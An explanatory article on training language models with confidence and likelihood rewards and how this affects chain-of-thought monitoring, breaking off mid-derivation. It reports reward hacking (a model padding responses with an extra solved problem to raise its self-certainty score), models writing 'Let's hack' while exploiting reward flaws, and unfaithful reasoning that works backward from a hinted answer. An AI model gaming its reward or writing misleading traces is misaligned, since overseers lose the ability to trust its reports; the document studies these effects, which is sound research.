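# Rewarding language models for confident reasoning, and what it does to chain-of-thought monitoring

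## How a model's own probabilities become a training reward

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every piece it could write next. Since about 2024, developers have improved these models at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scoring rule is usually an outside check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running software tests, and researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. Such checks are expensive to build, and for many questions none exists.

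Two families of methods compute the reward from the model's own probabilities. A confidence reward is high when the model's predictions are sharply concentrated, and it needs no answer key. A likelihood reward is high when the model, after writing out its reasoning, gives a large probability to a known reference answer. Both change the reasoning text that models write before they answer. AI companies also use that text for safety, because it sometimes shows that a model is about to misbehave. Whether these rewards make the text a worse guide to a model's behaviour depends a good deal on what they score.

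### Next-token probabilities and the chain of thought

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or symbols. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes how the model generates them. The model takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the texts it may write.

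On harder problems, the model writes intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or trace, before its final answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) splits each response into a trace and an answer, and treats the trace as a hidden variable that should make the correct answer more likely.

The trace is part of the model's computation. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) and describe the trace as a form of working memory. A reward that changes the trace may therefore change how the model solves problems as well as how it presents the solution.

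### One round of training

Several of the best-known experiments with confidence rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current policy writes a group of G responses, and the scoring rule gives each response a reward r. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

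Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of response i, and it applies equally to every token in the response. The update raises the probability of a response's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Subtracting an average reward makes the training signal less noisy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* that a baseline that depends only on the situation reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction. PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that memory by using the group's average reward instead. However, it needs more samples per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, because it calculates each response's advantage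 by comparison with the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, while *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of three confidence rewards, used eight.

GRPO has two mechanisms that keep the policy from changing too fast. The first, clipping, removes any further gain in the objective once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its old value in the favoured direction. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. GRPO estimates, token by token, the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. It multiplies the estimate by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the training objective, without changing the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, while Zhang and colleagues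 set it at 0.005, an eighth of that value.

When a confidence score replaces the outside check, dividing by the standard deviation can turn slight differences in confidence into a training signal as large as the one from verifiable rewards. Suppose a model writes four responses and two are correct. The verifiable rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the same responses have confidence scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8.

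The two rewards differ most when all four responses are wrong. A verifiable reward gives each of them zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. Confidence scores almost never tie, so a confidence reward still pushes the policy towards the most confident wrong response.

### What the reward scores

GRPO works the same way whatever the source of the reward r. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates rewards based on the model's certainty, on agreement among its samples, and on a stored reference. To understand the effect on the trace, it helps to split the certainty-based rewards further by whether the score covers the whole response or only its final answer.

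| What the reward scores | Typical score | Needs a reference answer? | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of the model's own response | Average entropy (with a minus sign), mean log-probability, or self-certainty | No | Confidence |
| The model's own final answer | Gap between the two most probable tokens | No | Confidence |
| Agreement among the model's sampled answers | Match with the most common answer | No | Confidence |
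| A reference answer, given the trace | Probability or log-probability of that answer | Yes | Likelihood |

Most of the best-known confidence rewards cover every token. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the external reward with self-certainty in a method called Intuitor, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses average entropy. With these rewards, the wording of each reasoning step directly affects the score.

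An answer-only reward doesn't score the reasoning trace, but training still changes the trace because it determines how confident the model is when it answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its taxonomy a method that averages the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices for each answer token. Prabhudesai and colleagues found some evidence for concentrating on the end of a response. Confidence correlated with accuracy most strongly in the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and only weakly in the early ones.

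Agreement rewards are computed from sampled answers rather than token probabilities. In the simplest version, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A graded version groups answers by meaning, and each response's reward is the share of samples in its group. Both count as confidence rewards because the share of samples that agree estimates how concentrated the model's distribution over answers is. Both also need answers that software can compare, which, as He and colleagues point out, suits mathematics better than most other tasks.

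Likelihood rewards take an extra step, which *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes. Software keeps the model's response up to the final answer, replaces that answer with the reference answer, and feeds the altered text back into the current policy. The reward is the log-probability of the reference tokens. *RLPR* (2025) makes the same substitution but averages the tokens' probabilities, because their product varied too much and was very sensitive to small differences such as a synonym. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares log-probability with plain probability, notes that neither needs a verifier.

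A likelihood reward can give partial credit. A trace that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 20% earns more than one that leaves it at 1%, even though the model would still usually answer wrongly after either. *RLPR* uses a likelihood reward, because the answer it scores comes from the training data, although it describes the reward as the model's internal evaluation of its reasoning, which sounds like a confidence reward.

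### Three measures of confidence

The confidence rewards that cover a whole response differ in how they turn a distribution into a number. Let pₜ(v) be the probability the model gives to token v at position t, yₜ the token it wrote there, T the length of the response, and V the vocabulary size. All logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

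H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the response, so more concentrated distributions give a higher reward.

Mean log-probability looks only at the tokens the model wrote:

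(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

Zhang and colleagues list mean log-probability as trajectory-level entropy, while Yang and colleagues reverse the sign and call it sequence surprisal. Averaged over all the tokens the model might draw at a position, log pₜ(yₜ) equals −H(pₜ), so mean log-probability is a noisy estimate of the entropy reward, based on a single draw at each position. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so without the division by T, each extra token could lower the score but never raise it, and short responses would have an advantage. An earlier version of the reward lacked this division, and Zhang and colleagues added it.

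Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, in which every token has probability 1/V:

(1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty as a way to pick the best of many responses, before anyone used it as a training reward. They took 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fairly hard competition problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. A score equivalent to mean log-probability separated the two poorly and favoured responses that gave no answer.

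Entropy and self-certainty can disagree about which of two distributions is the more confident. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a single position:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | 0.90 | 1.27 |

A is more confident than B when measured by entropy, but less confident when measured by self-certainty. The entropy ranking fits ordinary intuition, since A has one clear favourite and B is split almost evenly between two tokens.

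The two measures differ because they weight tokens differently. Entropy weights each token's term by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V, and the size of the logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Each 5% token in A adds about 0.40 to the score, while each 1% token in B adds about 0.80. The favoured tokens subtract a little in both cases. Self-certainty therefore rewards a model for ruling tokens out, whether or not it has settled on one of those that remain.

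Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the few plausible next tokens make up a tiny part of the sum, and the score depends mostly on how low a probability the model gives each of the others. This may matter less over a whole training run than at one position. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on any of the three measures lowers the policy's entropy, though the proofs for self-certainty and mean log-probability assume an idealised policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every situation.

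### What a high probability means

Each of these numbers measures how the model predicts the next token from the text so far, not whether the reasoning is true. Suppose a trace gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 as 16 instead of 13. Every token in the line "5 + 12 + 16 = 33" may then be highly probable because the line follows from the earlier text, even though the perimeter is wrong. A correct but unusual step can also have a low probability because few texts include it.

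Confidence carries some information about errors. Kang and colleagues show a model solving a quadratic equation twice, once with a mistake in the first step. Self-certainty stayed lower through the later steps of the flawed solution, even though the model carried out those steps correctly. That is a single example, and their broader results are more mixed. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, choosing the most self-certain response was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses. They also warn that some samples have spuriously high confidence.

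Confidence rewards rely on a statistical link between being confident and being right, and the strength of that link may vary with the model and the kind of problem. Yang and colleagues say that neither entropy nor surprisal should be treated as a probability of being correct without further calibration, meaning a check of confidence against the actual rate of right answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who argue for training on confidence, acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee correctness.

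Likelihood rewards are better grounded, since the reference answer is normally right. But the score measures only how probable the model considers that answer after the trace, not whether the argument is sound. A trace could score well by stating the answer with no supporting steps. If the model already gave the answer a high probability without a trace, almost any trace could score well. *RLPR* addresses the second problem by subtracting the reference answer's probability without the trace. Yang and colleagues caution that even this does not establish that the trace caused the difference.

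### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

None of the formulas above includes a term for how much a reader can learn from the trace, so any effect training has on this is a by-product. Researchers describe such effects with three words that are easy to confuse.

Korbak and colleagues use "monitor" to mean an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) use "monitorability" to mean the monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour. The property might be what influenced an answer, which steps led to it, or whether the output cheats on a coding task. Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the property, and the same trace can help a monitor predict one property but not another.

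Faithfulness is how well the trace matches the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the result. It need not record every internal operation. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a complete chain of reasoning and compare it with the text.

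Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Under their scoring, a trace can be legible even if its reasoning is confused or gives the reader no information about the final output. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer.

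A trace can be legible and still unfaithful. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary multi-step solution, with an intermediate value of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. An analysis of its internal activity found that the model had worked backward from the hinted answer, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

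It can also be hard to tell from clear text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compare two sentences from a model's solution to a geometry problem, both expressing doubt about whether the solution contains an error. They restarted the solution many times from before and after each sentence and counted how often the model reached the same final answer. The first sentence made no difference to that rate, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

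Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be a useful safety layer even if it leaves out part of the reasoning. They report that models exploiting a flaw in their reward often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can catch that kind of cheating from a very incomplete trace, but it needs a more complete one to detect hidden influences on an answer. Bürger and colleagues estimate that, in a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without a trace. The traces almost never mentioned that influence.

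## The case for using confidence in place of a grader

Supporters of confidence rewards first point out that checking answers takes a lot of work. A verifiable reward for mathematics needs correct solutions, and one for programming needs thorough tests and somewhere to run them. Zhao and colleagues argue that these requirements limit training to a few carefully prepared subjects. Developers can instead train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, but this takes a lot of human labelling and may build the labellers' biases into the reward. Zhao and colleagues also consider future models whose work people can no longer easily judge, and which would need some internal signal to keep improving.

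Confidence could be that signal, because models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam who has no outside help and revises each answer until fairly sure of it.

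A confidence reward can help as long as the correct responses to a question tend to be more confident than the incorrect ones, because GRPO compares only responses to the same question. Confidence does not have to equal the probability of being right.

### Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea with Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. Their main experiments trained small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. Each update used seven responses to each of 128 problems, so one pass through the data took 58 updates. For comparison, they trained the same models with the usual reward for matching the answer key, keeping all other settings the same.

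They then tested the models on held-out MATH problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unlike anything in the training data. They later repeated the experiment on larger Qwen models, Meta's Llama, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, whose training data is public. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | MATH: before | MATH: Intuitor | MATH: answer keys | LiveCodeBench: before | LiveCodeBench: Intuitor | LiveCodeBench: answer keys |
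|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Intuitor raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score by 6.8 points without answer keys, about three-quarters of the gain from training with them. It also raised the programming score by about two-thirds, while training with answer keys slightly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues think Intuitor generalizes better because it rewards the whole response, not only the result.

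The programming advantage looks less general in the rest of the data. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the two rewards produced nearly the same LiveCodeBench scores. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain also depended on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model. Without the penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, lower than the original model, although its mathematics score barely changed.

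Training on confidence also seems to stop improving a model sooner than training with answer keys does. After ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model had reached 61.8% on MATH with Intuitor, slightly above its final score. With answer keys, it had reached 59.6% and later reached 63.6%. Confidence may therefore be more useful before training with answer keys than as a replacement for it. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass with answer keys reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with answer keys. Averaging the two signals in a single pass gave 63.2%.

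Some of the largest gains came from models learning to respond properly to chat-style prompts, not from learning arithmetic. After training on its own confidence, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before training, it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

A substitute for a grader is most needed in tasks that lack one, and mathematics and programming already have graders. Of the tasks Zhao and colleagues tested, the closest to one without a grader was AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to open-ended instructions. Intuitor raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 4.5% to 12.8%, while training with answer keys raised it to 8.5%. On Llama, answer keys did better, with a win rate of 13.6% compared with 12.4% for Intuitor.

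### Entropy as a loss and as a reward

Agarwal and colleagues used entropy in two ways. Their fine-tuning method samples one response to each prompt, computes the entropy at every position, and adjusts the model's weights directly to lower it. This sharpens the distribution at every position, whether or not the response is good. Their reinforcement learning method samples four responses to each prompt and makes the lower-entropy ones more probable. One version of the reward uses the total entropy of the full distributions across all positions, and the other uses the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote.

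They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming prompts, after discarding the labels from both sets. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. RLOO, a method related to GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

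| Training | Uses labels? | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Entropy as a fine-tuning loss | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Entropy reward, whole distribution | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Entropy reward, written tokens only | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |

The whole-distribution reward scored between the two label-based methods on both kinds of task. Fine-tuning came close in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but hardly helped with programming. Labels may still have played a small part, because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run. If they measured accuracy on that set, as is usual, they needed the correct answers.

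The same paper shows where the method fails. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLOO with labels raised the score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the three entropy methods reached only 41.0% to 42.2%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama began with weaker mathematical reasoning, so its confidence was a poorer guide to correctness. They also tested the method on predicting how a person would respond to a new situation from statements about their values. Accuracy started at 65.9% and never rose above 66.3%. They conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for quality on tasks of this kind, which is a problem for a method meant for tasks where graders don't work.

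### Which tokens to score

Prabhudesai and colleagues call their entropy reward RENT. Before choosing which tokens to use, they compared nine options, including the first or last part of the response, random tokens, everything after an equals sign, and the final answer alone. For each option, they measured how well low entropy correlated with accuracy before any training.

Late tokens correlated best with accuracy, but the final answer's tokens alone correlated only weakly, which does not support the special role that the paper's introduction gives to the final answer. A model may have largely settled on an answer before writing it, and would then give that answer a high probability whether the preceding work was right or wrong. However, these correlations come from an untrained model, so they do not show what would happen if training rewarded only the answer tokens.

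Their most useful control separates better reasoning from better formatting. Benchmark software often marks a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in the wrong place, so fixing the format can look like an improvement in mathematics. They therefore also trained each of six models with a reward only for correct formatting. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward raised the MATH500 score from 76.2% to 77.4%, and RENT raised it to 82.3%. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, the scores were 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT.

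Most of these experiments trained models with RENT on the same questions used to test them, though without the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues present this as a way to adapt a model to a task, which is reasonable, but the results are weak evidence of how well the models would do on new questions. GSM8K was the exception, with separate questions for training and testing, and RENT beat the format reward there on only three of the six models. The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, which scored 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward.

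### Training on a single question

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to lower its entropy, using a single problem and ten updates. The model's score rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. That average equaled the average of a model trained with verifiable rewards on 129,000 problems.

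The problem asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. Gao and colleagues chose it from a large pool because the model solved it only some of the time. Checking this required an answer key, so the selection relied on labels even though the training used none. The stored answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7. This error would not have affected training, because the entropy loss doesn't use the answer.

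The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from a single problem. Gao and colleagues say the method reshapes the model's distribution and unlocks ability it already had. Average performance peaked at about the tenth update and then fell, even though entropy kept falling. Across 16 runs that differed only in their random seed, average scores could differ by a factor of two. The headline figures are peaks, so a developer without labelled test questions might not know which run to keep or when to stop it.

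The benefit depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's six-benchmark average rose from 32.0% to 33.1%, but its MATH500 score fell from 49.0% to 42.6%. For a Qwen model already trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the average fell from 49.3% to 44.5%.

### Scoring only the final answer

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, take confidence from the answer alone. A frozen model begins ten responses to each question, each with a different one of its ten most probable first tokens, and continues each by always choosing the most probable next token. Software finds the final answer in each response and averages the gap between the model's first and second choices over the answer's tokens. It then ranks the ten responses by that gap.

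The ranking becomes training data for a separate reward model, which learns to predict which responses the frozen model would be confident about. The policy then trains against that reward model with PPO. Although the original score covers only the answer, the reward model scores the whole response, so the wording of the trace can still affect the reward. In the examples that van Niekerk and colleagues show, the reward model gives high scores to intermediate steps and lower ones to a wordy explanation.

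This reward model provides a direct test of how well confidence indicates quality. Its two versions agreed with human annotators on 76% and 81% of pairs of mathematical responses, compared with 97% for reward models built on human preferences. Confidence is therefore a guide to quality well above chance, but clearly inferior to human labels where those exist.

The method also aims to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between each group's confidence and its actual accuracy, so lower is better. The results, in percent, were best where the starting point was poor:

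| Model and task | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Calibration error: before | Calibration error: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common-sense questions | 54.5 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, elementary science | 97.0 | 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

Rewarding confidence can make a model less overconfident. In one example, the trained model gave the same wrong answer as before, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell from 99.3% to 71.2%. This may be because PPO rewards the kind of response that tends to end in a confident answer, and does not directly raise the probability of each answer. A simpler version that skipped the reward model and trained directly on the ranked pairs made calibration worse on the common-sense questions, with an error of 30.9%.

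van Niekerk and colleagues are frank about the risks. If a model is confidently wrong because it lacks a fact, the method may reinforce the error. Over repeated rounds, they warn, it could also produce reasoning that is highly confident but sycophantic or contrary to what people want. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### The claim that traces become more interpretable

Zhao and colleagues say that self-certainty promotes "more coherent, well-justified, and interpretable explanations" as well as higher scores. This is the most attractive part of the case for anyone hoping to monitor a model through its chain of thought.

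The evidence offered is that models trained with Intuitor explain themselves more. On tasks that asked for reasoning inside a structured data format, these models often reasoned in ordinary prose before filling in the format. On programming problems, they often wrote a plan before the code. For example, when asked to count the passengers over 60 in a list of records, the Intuitor model lists four steps and then gives a short program. The model trained with answer keys gives the same program with no explanation.

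To measure the change, Zhao and colleagues took ten random LiveCodeBench questions and sorted the outputs from successive stages of training into invalid code, valid code without reasoning, and valid code with reasoning. The model first learned to write valid code and later began to add reasoning. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the researchers checked only whether reasoning was present. They didn't check whether a reader could follow it or whether it influenced the code, and they didn't test a monitor.

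In the passenger example, both models wrote the same code, so the four-step plan may have guided the program or may only describe a program the model would have written anyway. The plan is legible, but its presence is not evidence that it is faithful.

A clear explanation can also accompany code that does not work. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a response from the fiftieth update of a programming run. It contains a five-step plan, a program to count types of terrain in regions of a map, and a description of each function, and it ends with an assurance that the code should solve the problem. The program would crash on the first region because it tries to split a single number into four coordinates. The explanation would mislead a reader who did not check the code, where the mistake is visible.

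Zhao and colleagues suggest that explanations appear because the model learns to write traces that it can better understand itself. Self-certainty measures how sharply the model predicts its next tokens, so text that is easy for the model to continue scores well. Plain, orderly prose is often easy to continue, which would explain the tidy plans, but so are padding and familiar arguments that have little to do with the answer.

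An example from van Niekerk and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their trained Gemma model answers a question about a man's purchases by stating the total first and then repeating the facts from the prompt. They describe this as post-hoc rationalisation. The text after the answer cannot have helped the model reach it.

### Gaming a fixed scorer

A model trained to raise a score may find ways to do so without doing better work. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when they used a frozen copy of the original model to compute self-certainty. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained began to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its response. Self-certainty is averaged over tokens, so adding easy, predictable text raises the score of the whole response. Response length rose sharply and accuracy collapsed.

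They reply that the scorer should change along with the policy. In Intuitor's main experiments, the current policy scores its own responses, and in a direct comparison this version trained stably while the one with the frozen scorer failed. After training, self-certainty also separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better in the Intuitor model than in the model trained with answer keys, although the Intuitor model was more confident overall. If the model had learned to inflate its confidence indiscriminately, the separation should have shrunk.

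This is good evidence for the runs they tested, but updating the scorer does not remove the incentive. Predictable padding still raises the average score, no matter which version of the model computes it. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their original settings to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it already tended to solve the problem and then move on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses before training became stable. With a higher learning rate, performance rose briefly and then declined. They also report that entropy rewards caused their smallest model to repeat itself.

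A person reading the traces can at least spot an extra solved problem easily. Padding that looked like relevant reasoning would matter more, and none of these experiments tested for it.

### Random rewards raise scores too

The strongest objection is that some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a similar gain from rewarding confidence is weak evidence that confidence identifies good reasoning.

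With random rewards, the pushes towards and away from any response should cancel out on average. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Clipping favours behaviour that was already common before training. In this model, one such behaviour was writing code as part of the reasoning, which happened to correlate with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article on the study, reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65% to more than 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, and warns that low entropy can accompany poor solutions.

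Memorisation is another possible explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after the Qwen models were trained, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

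The study lists Intuitor and both entropy methods among the work that its findings call into question. However, its arithmetic experiments tested correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards, but not a confidence reward. It shows that Qwen's MATH-500 results are suspect, but not how a confidence reward would perform on problems that had not leaked into its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes part of the memorisation theory instead of proving it.

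The starting scores are also a problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a standard prompt, since improving the prompt requires no training. Agarwal and colleagues report a starting score of 43.8% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Gao and colleagues report 53.0% for the same model. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format alone sharply lowered this model's scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for that drop.

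Rewarding a model for uncertainty instead of confidence can also appear to work. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier finding that training to raise entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues respond that training only to raise entropy does not converge and eventually collapses, while their own method converges on large datasets.

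Supporters point to experiments that used random rewards as a control. When Zhao and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-3B, its performance deteriorated badly. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the same control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 50.2% over five benchmarks before this training, 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with Intuitor and 57.7% with RENT. Random rewards and a reward for formatting gave almost identical scores on each benchmark, so random rewards may have done little more than correct where the model put its answers. The confidence rewards improved scores further, but only by a few points, compared with 20 or more in the most striking reports.

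Intuitor also improved other model families, including Llama, for which random rewards do little. It gained 4.0 points in mathematics on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 7.0 on OLMo-2, close to the gains from answer keys in both cases. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can check it for leaked test questions, though this doesn't mean anyone has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, the 2026 conference version of the single-question study, addresses the memorisation objection more directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with test questions removed, and entropy minimisation still produced substantial gains.

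Memorisation therefore cannot explain every improvement. But results on models other than Qwen vary. Zhao and colleagues found gains close to those from training with answer keys, while Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found almost no gains on Llama-3.1-8B. These experiments used different methods, model versions and starting prompts, and nobody has yet directly compared the confidence rewards on a model with clean training data and problems it could not have seen.

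## The case for treating the chain of thought as a hidden variable

A confidence reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, because it never compares them with anything outside the model. A likelihood reward scores reasoning by how probable it makes a known answer. Many datasets suit this approach because they pair questions with answers but leave out the reasoning, which is expensive to have people write by hand. The missing reasoning can be treated as a hidden, or latent, variable, meaning something that shapes the data but does not appear in it. Statisticians have well-tested methods for training models that contain such variables.

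### Adding up every route to the answer

Let x be the question, z the trace and y the known answer. The model writes the trace with probability p(z ∣ x), and then writes the answer with probability p(y ∣ x, z). Its total probability of reaching the answer is a sum over all possible traces:

p(y ∣ x) = Σ_z p(z ∣ x) · p(y ∣ x, z)

This total is the marginal likelihood. The training objective is to raise its logarithm, averaged over the questions in the dataset. No computer can evaluate the sum directly, because it has a term for every text the model could write.

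To improve the model, training needs the gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises log p(y ∣ x) fastest. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives the first line below. The identity ∇f = f · ∇ log f, applied to each term of the sum, gives the second:

∇ log p(y ∣ x) = (1 / p(y ∣ x)) · Σ_z ∇[p(z ∣ x) · p(y ∣ x, z)]

= Σ_z [p(z ∣ x) · p(y ∣ x, z) / p(y ∣ x)] · [∇ log p(z ∣ x) + ∇ log p(y ∣ x, z)]

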